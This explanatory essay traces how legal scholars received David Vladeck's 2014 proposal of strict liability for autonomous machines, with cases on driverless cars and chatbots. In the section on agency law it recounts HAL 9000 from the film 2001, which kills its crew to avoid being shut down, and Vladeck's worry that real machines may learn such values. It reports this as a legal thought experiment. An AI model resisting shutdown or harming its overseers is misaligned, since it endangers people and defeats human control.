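# The reception, criticism and influence of David Vladeck's "Machines Without Principals"

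## What Vladeck argued in 2014

David Vladeck's *Machines Without Principals* is an essay on who should pay when a machine that runs without human control injures someone. The Washington Law Review published it in March 2014, in a symposium issue on artificial intelligence and the law. Its main example is the driverless car, which Google was then testing on public roads with a person in the driver's seat. Vladeck thought existing law was adequate for most accidents. For the few that nobody can trace to a human mistake, he proposed that victims should be compensated without having to prove anyone at fault.

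Vladeck is a law professor at Georgetown University who spent more than 25 years at the Public Citizen Litigation Group, a public interest law firm. According to Georgetown Law, he also ran the consumer protection bureau of the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, from 2009 to 2013.

### The legal terms

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. A court asks what a careful person would have done and whether the defendant did less. Under strict liability, the defendant must pay for the harm even if it took every precaution.

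Product liability law makes sellers and manufacturers pay for harm from defective products. This liability is only partly strict, although lawyers usually call it strict. If a single copy of a product is flawed (a manufacturing defect), it doesn't matter how careful the maker was. If the flaw is in the product's design (a design defect), courts often compare the design with the available alternatives. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), a paper on AI agents, notes that this inquiry resembles negligence. Much of Vladeck's complaint about current law concerns how hard it is to prove a design defect.

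An agent acts on behalf of a principal, which can be a person or a firm, and under the principal's control. Employers are liable for wrongs that their employees commit on the job, even when the employer did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. Bottomley and Thaldar (2023), in *Liability for harm caused by AI in healthcare*, give the example of a doctor who is liable when a medical student under the doctor's supervision harms a patient. The liability ends where the control ends, so an employee who abandons the job for his own purposes is no longer acting as an agent. Vladeck's title comes from the idea that a sufficiently independent machine might have no principal.

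### Two questions

Vladeck regarded the advanced machines of 2014, such as surgical robots and autopilots, as tools whose actions could be traced to the people who designed and programmed them. He expected fully autonomous machines to be different, because they would act on information they had gathered themselves, in situations their makers had not foreseen. A machine can meet this description fairly easily. It need not be conscious, and only has to learn how to handle some situations that its program leaves open.

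He then divides the liability problem in two. If the accident traces to a human error by someone other than the driver, such as a bad design, a faulty part or a missing instruction, he thinks product liability applies with little change. He sees no reason to treat a thinking machine differently from any other tool in such cases, except perhaps to hold it to a higher standard. If nobody can reasonably trace the accident to a design, manufacturing or programming error, or to any other human act, he thinks the law needs a new rule. He assumes throughout that the person in the car takes no part in driving it, to keep human drivers out of the problem.

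Vladeck concedes that unexplained accidents may "prove to be the null set", because courts can already deal with many failures that engineers cannot explain. They can infer from the accident itself that the product was defective. This "inference of defect" is related to the negligence doctrine *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself").

Vladeck's example is Toyota. Drivers complained more than 60,000 times that certain Toyota and Lexus cars accelerated on their own and would not stop. Engineers searched exhaustively and found no specific defect. Toyota still settled a class action by owners over their economic losses for $1.3 billion and other relief. An Oklahoma jury then awarded $3 million in an injury case without knowing what had made the car accelerate, and Toyota moved to settle about 400 more injury claims. In one of those, a federal court had refused to rule for Toyota before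 trial, although the plaintiff could not identify a precise defect in the software. Vladeck takes these cases as proof that existing law can handle cases where the evidence strongly suggests a defect that nobody can isolate.

The inference is limited because, under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law, the plaintiff has to show that the failure was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect. A single strange failure in one car does not form a pattern, as tens of thousands of similar complaints do. Vladeck was therefore worried about a narrow set of failures that are rare, that nobody can trace to a defect, and that contradict the way the designers meant the car to make decisions. He had no real case of this kind, so he built a hypothetical one.

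### Mrs. Arnold runs into the street

The hypothetical starts from a real lawsuit, *Arnold v. Reuther*, which a Louisiana appeals court decided in 1957. Mrs. Arnold hurried across Canal Street in New Orleans without looking, and Mr. Reuther hit her while turning left. She admitted her own negligence but argued that he had the last clear chance to avoid the accident. The court disagreed, saying that a human being is not "a mechanical robot" and needs a fraction of a second to react.

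Vladeck imagines Mrs. Arnold in front of a driverless car, where that excuse would not apply. He expects courts to stop asking what a reasonable human driver would have done. They would probably ask instead whether the car performed as well as most other driverless cars and met its manufacturer's specification.

A plaintiff who claims a design defect faces one of two tests, depending on the state. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if it made the product more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk. Whether the alternative is reasonable depends partly on its cost, so the plaintiff has to show that the extra safety was worth the price.

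Vladeck then considers two versions of the accident, neither involving a mechanical fault in the car. The industry figure is the distance within which a car should be able to stop or swerve after it detects something, so a smaller figure is a stricter standard.

Suppose the industry figure is 12 feet and the car's sensors could detect Mrs. Arnold at 15 feet. The car hit her despite having three feet more than it should have needed, so she probably wins under both tests. Buyers reasonably expect a car to meet the industry's standard, and she doesn't have to propose a better design because the market has already shown that 12-foot performance is worth what it costs.

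If the numbers are reversed, the industry figure is 15 feet and the sensors detect her only at 12, so most driverless cars, perhaps all of them, would have hit her. The outcome of the consumer expectations test becomes uncertain. Jurors who believe the publicity about accident-free cars may side with her, while others may think that no car can stop for a person who darts out. Manufacturers can also lower those expectations through what they tell the public. Under the risk-utility test, she must show that cutting the stopping distance from 15 feet to 12 would prevent enough harm to justify the expense. She needs an engineer and probably an economist to show this, and the manufacturer will bring its own experts. Vladeck thinks she might still win, but that the expense could be daunting for a single plaintiff.

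Her case would be far easier if a sensor had failed, because a part that does not meet the manufacturer's specification has a manufacturing defect.

Vladeck does not call for a new rule even in the version where Mrs. Arnold may well lose. People designed the car's sensors and brakes, so the accident traces back to people, and product liability law can resolve her claim, even if she gets nothing. In his argument, an uncompensated victim is therefore not enough to justify strict liability.

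### The car that brakes gently

A third version adds the extra element: the designers have programmed the car to avoid hitting a human at all costs. When Mrs. Arnold darts out again, the car can turn sharply into a brick wall, which would probably spare her but put its passengers at some risk. Or it can brake hard, which might not stop it in time and might cause the car behind to run into it. The designers meant the car to take the wall, knowing that the car was sturdy enough to protect its passengers.

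The car does neither. It brakes gently, misses the wall, avoids a collision with the car behind, and hits and injures Mrs. Arnold.

Vladeck finds each of her possible claims weak. He rules out a manufacturing defect because the mechanical parts worked perfectly. The consumer expectations test is unlikely to help, since jurors have no settled expectations about such an odd situation. That leaves the risk-utility test, which would probably require her to identify a better design. That would be hard, because the designers had already programmed the car to do the right thing, and she cannot propose a return to human drivers, who crash far more often. The jury may also decide that the car behaved sensibly, because it slowed down and kept its passengers safe.

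Vladeck's argument is weakest where he dismisses the manufacturing claim, because he considers only the hardware. The Restatement passage he cites defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the product's "intended design", and a car that violates its most important instruction could meet that definition. One could argue that the flaw is in the design if every copy of the software would have done the same, but that would give Mrs. Arnold at least the beginning of a design claim. His example shows convincingly that her case would be expensive and uncertain, but less convincingly that no human error was involved.

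### Strict liability for the remainder

Vladeck proposes strict liability "completely uncoupled from notions of fault" for these accidents. He says courts would, in effect, compel the makers to insure the public. Victims would still go to court, because he does not want a no-fault scheme that replaces lawsuits with mandatory insurance.

The essay is not entirely consistent about the legal mechanism. In the introduction, Vladeck proposes inferring a defect from the accident itself, "even if there is compelling evidence" against one. Later he no longer relies on a defect at all. The victim receives the same money under either version. But an ordinary inference can be rebutted by contrary evidence, so one that survives compelling contrary evidence is in effect strict liability.

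Courts have long applied strict liability to unusually dangerous activities, and one might expect Vladeck to put driverless cars in that category. He refuses, because he expects them to be much safer than the cars they replace. Human-driven traffic in the United States produced more than 5.3 million crashes and 32,000 deaths in 2011. So he needs other grounds, and he gives four:

1. People who suffer injury through no fault of their own deserve redress, even when nobody can explain the failure. (Mrs. Arnold, who ran into traffic without looking, is an awkward plaintiff for this argument.)
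2. The makers can absorb the cost or spread it over all buyers through the price of the car. The victim can do neither.
3. Lawsuits over complex products are enormously expensive, and the money is better spent on victims than on lawyers and experts. Vladeck suggests that Toyota may have settled for this reason, though he admits that the company never said so.
4. Innovators can plan around a predictable rule more easily than around an uncertain search for fault.

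Only the argument about redress deals specifically with failures that nobody can explain. The arguments about cost and predictability apply about as well to the version with the 15-foot standard, where Vladeck is content with ordinary law. A reader persuaded by them could reasonably ask why strict liability should be limited to unexplained accidents.

Vladeck names two possibilities for who would pay. The companies that built the car could be jointly liable under a variation on "common enterprise" liability, or the car itself could be liable as a legal person with its own insurance.

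### Readers and citations

Teachers have used the essay in several countries. It appears in *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, an open online casebook, and in the 2018 and 2020 syllabuses of a training course on AI and intellectual property by CEIPI, an institute in Strasbourg. At National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan, Lin (2022) listed it as optional reading in *Artificial Intelligence Law & Policy*, and did so again in 2024. Readers have sometimes missed the pun in the title. Lin's reading lists have "Principles" instead of "Principals", and the casebook prints the correct word followed by "(sic)".

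The best available citation count comes from Chauhan, Gupta and colleagues (2025), who analyzed 154 publications on AI liability from the databases Scopus and Web of Science in *Liability of Artificial Intelligence System*. Vladeck's essay ranked second with 108 citations, behind a 2019 article on doctors who use AI, which had 168. Health care is now the center of the field. Chauhan and colleagues date their search to January 2024, but their average of nine citations a year for Vladeck's essay implies that they counted in 2025. They also report 460 citations "overall" but don't name the source, so 108 is the safer figure.

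Some of these citations only point readers to the literature. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022), a study of the burden of proof, lists the essay in its bibliography, and *Towards an effective transnational regulation of AI* (2021) names Vladeck among writers on liability for AI machines. Authors who describe the proposal tend to single out strict liability without fault. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019), an AI policy paper, calls it an interesting idea and, in essence, a court-run insurance system.

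The Brookings Institution's *Setting the standard of liability for self-driving cars* (2025) goes through all four of Vladeck's reasons, and his suggestion that courts should compare driverless cars with one another, before arguing for a different rule. It does not mention his concession that there may be no unexplained accidents.

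## Can a machine act on behalf of no one?

Vladeck's suggestion that the car itself could be a legal person follows from an argument about agency that he makes before discussing driverless cars. He illustrates it with HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship in Stanley Kubrick's 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

HAL works under the nominal command of two astronauts, Dave and Frank. They begin to doubt HAL and agree to shut it down if its warning about a failing antenna proves wrong. HAL, which can read lips, cuts Frank's oxygen hose during a spacewalk and then turns off life support for three sleeping crew members.

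### The argument from HAL

The argument has five steps:

1. An agent who defies the principal's instructions and goes off on a "frolic and detour" is no longer an agent.
2. HAL defied the most basic instruction a robot can have, which is not to harm people. By then it was an agent "of no one".
3. If a flaw in HAL's design, manufacture or programming caused this, its creators would almost certainly be liable. But the disobedience could instead be an unforeseen result of teaching a machine to think.
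4. A real learning machine could do something similar. Vladeck describes the car that brakes gently and hits Mrs. Arnold as the HAL question "in a more benign form".
5. The victim then has nobody to sue. The machine has no legal personhood, and its creators gave it the right instructions.

The first step is too strong. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which Vladeck cites, an employee acts outside the scope of employment by pursuing an independent course of conduct that is not meant to serve the employer at all, so disobedience alone is not enough. A delivery driver who speeds against company rules is still delivering parcels, and the car that braked gently was still carrying its passengers. Even HAL is a doubtful case, because it tells Dave that shutting it down would jeopardize the mission, and one could say it was serving its employer, though with terrible judgment.

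The fourth step has a different problem. Under Vladeck's definition, a machine can be autonomous without choosing to break a rule. This makes the argument relevant to machines that someone might build, but it also removes the defiance that was supposed to end the agency relationship. Employees routinely use their own judgment in unforeseen situations and remain agents.

### The car as policyholder

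In a 1984 case about a robotic pitching machine, a US appeals court remarked that "robots cannot be sued". Vladeck sees no reason in principle why that must remain true. Corporations are legal persons that pay their debts from their own income and assets. He credits the idea of giving machines this status to his Georgetown colleague Lawrence Solum, who wrote about legal personhood for artificial intelligences in 1992.

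For cars, Vladeck imagines a state law that makes insurance a condition of sale. The car would hold the policy, and the manufacturer, the suppliers and the purchaser might all pay into an insurance pool. If the policy lapsed, a "kill switch" could disable the car. An injured person would sue the car and collect from its insurer.

Vladeck thinks giving the machine legal personhood would resolve the agency question, because the machine would become a principal in its own right. It would also avoid the fiction of holding the makers liable "without a hint of fault", and owners would help pay for the risk.

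### Agency without personhood

Samir Chopra and Laurence White gave a different answer in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), published three years before Vladeck's essay, which does not cite it. They would apply agency law to artificial agents and proposed a category of legal agents without legal personhood. The acts of these agents could have legal consequences for a principal, although the machine itself could not be sued.

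Chopra and White's theory relies on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. Someone playing against a chess computer does best to assume that it knows the rules and wants to win, because working through its code would take far too long. Chopra and White want the law to treat software the same way.

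Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, objected that this attitude sometimes advances the law's goals and sometimes hinders them, and that the book has no theory for telling when it does either. For example, treating a purchasing program as if it meant to accept an offer helps hold its user to the deal, but treating a delivery robot as if it meant to run into someone may help its owner deny responsibility.

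The HAL argument has the same problem. Whether an employee has stopped acting for the employer depends partly on what the employee intended, so a court would have to attribute intentions to the machine before finding that the machine was no longer an agent.

Lawmakers have also hesitated over this question. Calo notes that the drafters of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law for American business transactions, added a discussion of "electronic agents" in 2003 but withdrew it in 2011 after states and industry opposed it.

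### Emergence instead of autonomy

Calo, then a law professor at the University of Washington, was working on much the same problem as Vladeck, but he describes it without claiming that a machine can stop having a principal. He was not responding to Vladeck, whom his article does not cite, and he tells readers they will find no references to HAL.

He calls this "emergence", meaning useful behaviour that a machine's makers did not predict. Ants do something similar when they follow simple rules and together accomplish complicated tasks. He avoids the word "autonomy" because it suggests that robots decide to act in a particular way, and he sees little to gain from "pretending contemporary robots exhibit anything like intent".

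Calo imagines someone who buys a robot with emergent behaviour and sends it to deliver a package. The robot does so in a way nobody expected and badly injures a bystander. He also mentions a real program by the artist Darius Kazemi that bought random items on Amazon, and asks what would happen if it bought Nazi memorabilia in France. In both cases there may be a victim but no perpetrator, because nobody intended the result or had reason to expect it. This is very close to Vladeck's unexplained accident.

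Calo identifies two legal requirements that emergence would strain, and both matter for Vladeck's proposal. One is foreseeability. A defendant is normally liable only for harm it could have foreseen, and Calo points out that this applies even under strict liability. Removing the need to prove fault, as Vladeck proposes, may therefore not be enough. A court could still hold that a car hitting a pedestrian is a foreseeable kind of accident, however odd the cause. That would be harder to say of a household robot that injured someone in a way nobody had imagined.

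*Res ipsa loquitur* also requires the plaintiff to show that the defendant had "exclusive control" of whatever caused the injury. In the classic case, a barrel fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, who did not have to prove what the warehouse owner had done wrong. Calo imagines a hospital where several robotic systems help to diagnose and treat one patient. Control might be divided among manufacturers and programmers, or nobody might effectively have it. Vladeck wants to extend the doctrine to cover unexplained accidents, and he would also have to relax the control requirement whenever a machine is the work of many firms.

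Vladeck and Calo also draw different lessons from the Toyota affair. Vladeck saw it as proof that existing law can cope. Calo reports that the US Department of Transportation had to borrow engineers from NASA, whose 2011 report cleared Toyota and blamed human error. He sees the episode as a reason to create a federal commission with expertise in robotics. It also shows that people can disagree about whether an accident is unexplained.

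In *The Path of Robotics Law*, a reply to Calo, Balkin (2015) also prefers "emergence" to "autonomy". He does not cite Vladeck either. He adds that learning is only one source of surprises. A robot may combine hardware, an operating system and applications from different companies, all of which change with every update, so an accident can be very hard to trace even if the machine has done nothing that resembles thinking.

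Balkin also predicted that people would play down emergence when a machine produced something valuable that they wanted to own, and emphasize it when the machine caused harm. This is a good reason to be wary of the HAL argument in court, since the defendant who benefits from the claim that a machine acted for no one will often be the company that deployed it.

### Bringing back the principal

Some scholars accept that accidents may be untraceable but deny that this leaves the machine without a principal. In *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), Anat Lior compared AI systems to employees, so that the people or firms behind them would be liable, as employers are, for the harm the systems cause.

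Huberman (2021) develops a detailed theory of this kind in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*. He cites Vladeck among the scholars who worry that victims will go uncompensated, and he shares the worry. He proposes holding the "deployer" liable, who can be the machine's user or distributor.

Vicarious liability ordinarily requires that an employee commits a tort (a civil wrong such as negligence) in the course of employment. Huberman replaces the employee with a machine and employment with deployment.

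His account of the third requirement is the best answer to Vladeck, because courts have often held employers liable for acts they never authorized and would have forbidden. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken Coast Guard seaman turned some wheels on the wall of a drydock for no apparent reason. His ship fell against the drydock and damaged it, and the government had to pay for the damage. The court thought damage done by seamen who came back drunk was a risk of running ships.

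The Supreme Court of Canada developed this reasoning in cases about sexual abuse. In *Bazley v. Curry* (1999), it held a residential care organization liable for an employee who had abused children there, because the job gave him intimate, parent-like authority over them. In a companion case, it did not hold a recreational club liable for its program director. The club's activities took place in groups and in public, and he had lured children to his home. Both employees had completely betrayed their employers' purposes, and the court decided liability by asking whether the job had materially increased the risk of the wrong.

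HAL's employers would probably lose under this test because they gave HAL control of the ship's life support, which it used to kill three of its victims.

Huberman also argues that a machine is less likely than a person to abandon its work. An employee may do so to pursue private interests, but a machine, in his account, has none and acts only for its deployer's purposes. He therefore adopts Chopra and White's category of agents without personhood.

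He admits that treating machines as actors is a legal fiction. A machine cannot agree to become an agent, owe its principal loyalty or reimburse its deployer after an accident, as an employee may have to. Huberman replies that consent and duties of loyalty are needed only for agents with interests of their own. That seems right for a machine that simply carries out its deployer's goals. But Vladeck chose HAL because it came to value its own survival above human life without being programmed to, and he suspects that real machines may also learn values their creators did not intend. If they do, Huberman's reply is weaker, although the deployer could still be liable for creating the risk.

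This theory can help victims only when the machine has committed a tort. To decide whether it has, Huberman would compare the machine's outward behaviour with that of a reasonable person, much as the law professor Ryan Abbott had suggested for computers that replace human workers. If a self-driving car misses a stop sign that a reasonable driver would have noticed, and hits a pedestrian, the car has committed a tort, and nobody has to examine its software to establish that.

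But the car that braked gently might well pass this test. If it did, there would be no tort to attribute to anyone, and Mrs. Arnold would get nothing. Huberman accepts results like this because he thinks that paying for every injury a machine causes would be a form of absolute liability "foreign to tort law". Vladeck would compensate her anyway. Their disagreement is about more than agency, since a victim who has a principal to sue can still lose.

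They also differ over who should be the defendant. Huberman's defendant is the deployer, who may be an ordinary user, while Vladeck thinks it unfair to make an owner pay when the owner's conduct had nothing to do with the accident. He adds, however, that compulsory insurance for owners might be the simplest arrangement if driverless cars are safe enough to insure cheaply.

### Should machines be legal persons?

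The practical case for making machines legal persons is that a victim could sue one insured defendant without having to work out which of several companies was responsible. It doesn't depend on whether machines are conscious, since corporations are legal persons and aren't conscious either.

In Vladeck's version, however, compensation would come mainly from insurance. The people and firms who pay the premiums would provide the money, and a legislature could require them to buy a policy without making the car a person. Vladeck himself notes that a court can already hear some claims against an object precisely because it is an object. But a wrecked car is worth little to the person it injured, so his proposal needs the insurance.

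The comparison with corporations also has a weakness. Calo recalls the old complaint that a corporation has no soul to damn and no body to kick. But a corporation has managers and shareholders who lose money when it pays damages and who can change how it behaves, while a car does not. Liability would make cars safer only if insurers charged more for dangerous models and the higher premiums affected buyers or manufacturers.

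Another objection is about rights. Calo imagines a machine that claims to be self-aware and demands the right to reproduce by copying itself. The copies then demand the vote. A democracy could not grant both demands, because a being that can copy itself indefinitely could outvote everyone else. This is a serious problem for full personhood, but not for Vladeck's proposal, which requires only that a car can be sued and hold an insurance policy. Calo is more receptive to Solum's modest suggestion that an artificial system might serve as a legal person for some purposes.

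The European Parliament took up the idea in February 2017, in a resolution on civil law rules for robotics. It asked the European Commission to consider several options, including a special legal status for robots "in the long run". The most sophisticated autonomous robots could then be "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they caused. The resolution did not create this status. The option resembles Vladeck's proposal, but that doesn't show that he influenced it, because scholars had discussed personhood for machines since at least 1992.

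More than 150 experts in fields such as robotics, law and ethics opposed the suggestion in an open letter in 2018. They thought it overestimated what robots could do. They also rejected the comparison with corporations, because human beings represent and direct a corporation. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the Commission concluded that legal personality was unnecessary, because the harm could and should be attributed to existing persons or organizations. This doesn't quite answer Vladeck, who was asking what to do when the harm can't be attributed to anyone's mistake. But the law can make someone pay without finding a mistake, and Vladeck himself proposed doing this by holding the makers strictly liable.

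### A chatbot at Air Canada

Air Canada came close to using the HAL argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after his grandmother's death when the airline's chatbot wrongly told him he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket. Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

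Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make it accurate. Moffatt won about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

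Air Canada's defence was the kind of opportunism that Balkin had predicted, and it failed. But the case is a weak test of Vladeck's argument. The dispute was over a small sum of money, and the tribunal found ordinary negligence by the company, so Vladeck would not have needed a new rule. No one showed that the chatbot had learned to depart from its instructions, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked.

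## Criticism of strict liability and the case for existing product law

Several American scholars expect ordinary liability law to handle driverless cars as well as it handled Air Canada's chatbot. They think courts can already deal with the problem that Vladeck's strict liability is meant to solve. Others object that strict liability makes machines more expensive and so delays the switch from human drivers to something safer.

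### Two defences of existing law

Hubbard's *Sophisticated Robots* (2014) concluded that American law already appropriately balances compensating injured people with encouraging innovation. The article appeared six months after Vladeck's essay, but Hubbard had presented an early version at a conference in 2012, so it did not begin as a reply.

Manufacturers protect people from dangerous robots by fencing the robots off, making them stop when someone comes near, or keeping a human in control. Hubbard points out that these measures make the robots much less useful. He expects society to accept somewhat more risk in return for more capable machines, as it did with cars, and he thinks ordinary liability law can manage that tradeoff. He therefore rejects both no-fault schemes meant to help victims and legal immunity meant to help manufacturers.

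Vladeck could accept most of this. They part ways only over accidents that nobody can trace to a human error.

Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, goes further, disputing that those accidents are a serious problem. Many scholars had argued that nobody could find the fault in a robot's millions of lines of software. Casey replies that plaintiffs don't need to, because they can prove fault indirectly from what the machine did, as they have long done with human drivers. The brain is at least as opaque as a neural network, and courts have never needed to understand it to decide whether someone drove carelessly. They use traffic codes, road signs and rules of thumb about reasonable behaviour.

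Casey's main example is a collision in San Francisco in December 2017. A self-driving car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, began to change lanes at 12 miles per hour, then returned to its original lane and clipped a motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson, who had moved into the gap. The police blamed Nilsson. He sued General Motors, alleging that the car itself had driven negligently. Casey thinks this was probably the first such claim in an American court. General Motors settled in 2018, so no court ruled on the claim.

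Casey adds that self-driving cars record their surroundings in great detail, which makes their accidents easier to reconstruct than ordinary ones. He counts more than 80 accidents involving fully automated systems in California and says that conventional analysis successfully handled all of them. This is useful evidence of how often investigators can tell what happened, but weaker evidence of what courts would do, because these were accident reports to a state agency and many of the collisions were minor.

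### When an accident is evidence of a defect

Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a court can infer a defect only if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from one and the court can conclude that it did not result solely from something else, such as misuse or bad maintenance. If the steering of a new car locks on a dry, empty road, a jury may conclude that the car was defective even if the wreck is too badly burned to examine.

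Vladeck cites two older aircraft autopilot cases that show how much a claim can depend on ruling out other causes. In *Nelson v. American Airlines* (1968), a plane suddenly descended and injured a passenger, possibly because of an autopilot fault. A California appeals court allowed an inference that the airline had been negligent, but said the airline could rebut it by showing that the autopilot did not cause the descent or that the cause could not have been prevented. In *Ferguson v. Bombardier* (2007), a military cargo plane crashed while on autopilot, and the plaintiffs had some evidence of a malfunction. The court found it equally credible that the crew had loaded the plane badly and a gust of wind had brought it down, which was consistent with the flight recorder data, and the plaintiffs lost.

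Casey accuses Vladeck of discussing this kind of inference favourably and then abruptly dismissing it because liability "has been difficult" to establish. The criticism is only partly fair. Vladeck made that remark about the autopilot cases, but his main worry was that a one-off failure like the one that injured Mrs. Arnold may not meet the "ordinarily" requirement.

A court could get around this by describing the accident more broadly. Nobody knows what usually causes a learning machine to brake gently when its designers told it to swerve into a wall. But when a car detects a pedestrian, has a safe way to avoid her and hits her anyway, a jury might well find that such an accident ordinarily results from a defect. The Restatement does not settle how broadly to describe an accident, so the size of Vladeck's remainder depends on the description a court chooses.

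Data logs can show that the car detected Mrs. Arnold and how hard it braked. They may not show why it braked gently, and they cannot establish whether doing so was reasonable. Casey's approach would therefore get her case to a jury more cheaply, but she could still lose.

Vladeck also thought that data from a car that constantly monitors itself would "shed considerable light" on its accidents, and that records from nearby cars might help. This was one reason he thought unexplained accidents would be rare. He and Casey disagree less about the facts than Casey's criticism suggests.

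### What the cases have turned on

#### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The largest test so far of a carmaker's liability for driving software came from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S equipped with Autopilot, which can steer and control speed but requires the driver to stay alert. He had dropped his phone and was reaching for it when he ran a stop sign at 65 miles per hour, according to Quimbee's case summary, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*. Autopilot had detected the stop sign and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. According to an order by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the car hit the Tahoe, which then struck two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

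In August 2025 a jury found that Tesla had sold a defectively designed car and failed to warn adequately of its risks. It assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla and two-thirds to McGee. Tesla was liable for about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

Tesla appealed, and in July 2026 business groups filed briefs supporting it. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis because Tesla did nothing reprehensible and the jury held the driver primarily responsible. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), a page about the appeal, lists the case as pending and describes the verdict as expanding product liability by imposing a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". Vladeck had discussed this kind of argument, noting that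 American courts have refused since the 1930s to treat an industry's customs as the limit of its duties, because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a good safety device.

*Benavides* was a dispute about a distracted driver and a system that allowed his distraction. It falls outside Vladeck's proposal because nobody had to explain why a machine behaved in a way its designers had not intended, and because Vladeck assumed a car whose occupant takes no part in driving.

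The data did show what had happened, but the plaintiffs had trouble getting it. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that Tesla had said it could not find key data from the crash, and that an expert for the plaintiffs then recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla denied deliberately hiding anything. The recorded evidence that Casey's argument relies on is not much use to a victim if the manufacturer controls it.

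Vladeck's rule could encourage manufacturers to preserve crash data, although he did not make this argument. Under existing law, a plaintiff who cannot explain a crash will often lose, so missing data tends to favour the manufacturer. If the manufacturer had to pay for unexplained accidents, it would have more reason to keep any record that might point to another cause. However, a company that expects the data to reveal a scandalous defect and lead to punitive damages may still prefer to leave the crash unexplained.

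#### A Cruise robotaxi

A 2023 accident in San Francisco is closer to Vladeck's example, because it involved a car with no human driver. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked, hit her and stopped. The robotaxi then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Engineers who examined the records for Cruise found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car carried out its usual manoeuvre of pulling out of traffic instead of staying where it was. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change the software, and reportedly settled with the woman for between $8 million and $12 million. An accident like this is a strong candidate for an ordinary design claim, even if it looks inexplicable from the outside, because it traces to a mistaken classification that a software update can prevent.

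#### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Product liability law applies only if the thing that failed is a product. Vladeck noted in 2014 that courts had usually treated computer code as a service, so customers sued over bad software under contract law. He saw this changing as software began to operate machines that injured people who had never bought the software. Whether software counts as a product matters less in a car accident, because the victim can sue the carmaker over the whole car.

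Whether the law treats software as a product matters a great deal for chatbots. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had been using its chatbot app, Character.AI, died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the alleged failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. This was a preliminary ruling by one trial court, and the parties settled in early 2026, before a jury could decide whether the design was defective.

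Garcia also blamed choices made by people. None of these three cases depended on an accident that nobody could explain, which gives some support to Hubbard and Casey, and to Vladeck's own suspicion that such accidents might not exist. But the sample is biased. Plaintiffs' lawyers prefer cases they can explain to a jury, and companies can settle the others before a court describes them, so an unexplained accident could easily be missing from the published decisions.

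### Abbott and the cost of safer machines

Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, treats strict liability as a tax on automation. Suppose a business can hire a human driver or buy a machine that does the same job at the same price. If the human causes an accident, the victim has to prove negligence. If the machine causes the same accident, the victim only has to prove a defect, which Abbott considers easier. The business should therefore prefer the human, even if the machine is safer.

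He gives the example of two vehicles, one driven by a human and one by a computer, that each travel 10 billion miles. The human causes one death per 100 million miles and the computer one per billion, so together they cause 110 deaths. Making the computer ten times safer would reduce the total to 101, while replacing the human with a second, unimproved computer would reduce it to 20. Once machines are much safer than people, putting more of them on the road can prevent more deaths than improving them further.

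Abbott therefore proposes a conditional discount:

1. The supplier must show that its machine is, on average, safer than a reasonable person.
2. If it succeeds, it is liable only for the machine's negligence. The court looks at what the machine did, and no longer at how people designed it.
3. The supplier still pays the damages, since a computer has no money.
4. If the safety claim turns out to be false, strict liability returns. Abbott imagines a company that predicts one death per 200 million miles when its cars actually cause one per 50 million.

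Later, when machines are clearly better than people and practical to use, Abbott would judge human drivers by what a computer would have done. A driver who hits a child would then be liable if an automated car would have stopped in time, however good the driver's reflexes. Abbott would eventually hold computers to the same standard. Courts would then compare one driverless car with others, which is where Vladeck expected them to begin.

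Abbott is not really responding to Vladeck, whom he cites once, in a footnote introduced by "Cf.", which lawyers use for a source that makes a different but comparable point. The footnote supports Abbott's view that the law should not distinguish between predictable and unpredictable machines, because the distinction makes no difference to the person who is run over. He does not discuss strict liability confined to unexplained accidents.

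### An example with invented numbers

How much of Abbott's objection applies to Vladeck's narrow rule depends on how many accidents the rule would cover. In an invented example, human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, 40 of them through negligence, and automated cars have 60 over the same distance. Of those 60, 12 trace to a defect, 3 are unexplained, and 45 have outside causes, such as other drivers. Each crash does the same amount of damage.

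| Rule | Crashes that lead to a payout |
|---|---|
| Human drivers, liable for negligence | 40 of 100 |
| Automated cars, product liability | 12 of 60 |
| Automated cars, product liability plus Vladeck's rule | 15 of 60 |
| Automated cars, liable for every crash | 60 of 60 |

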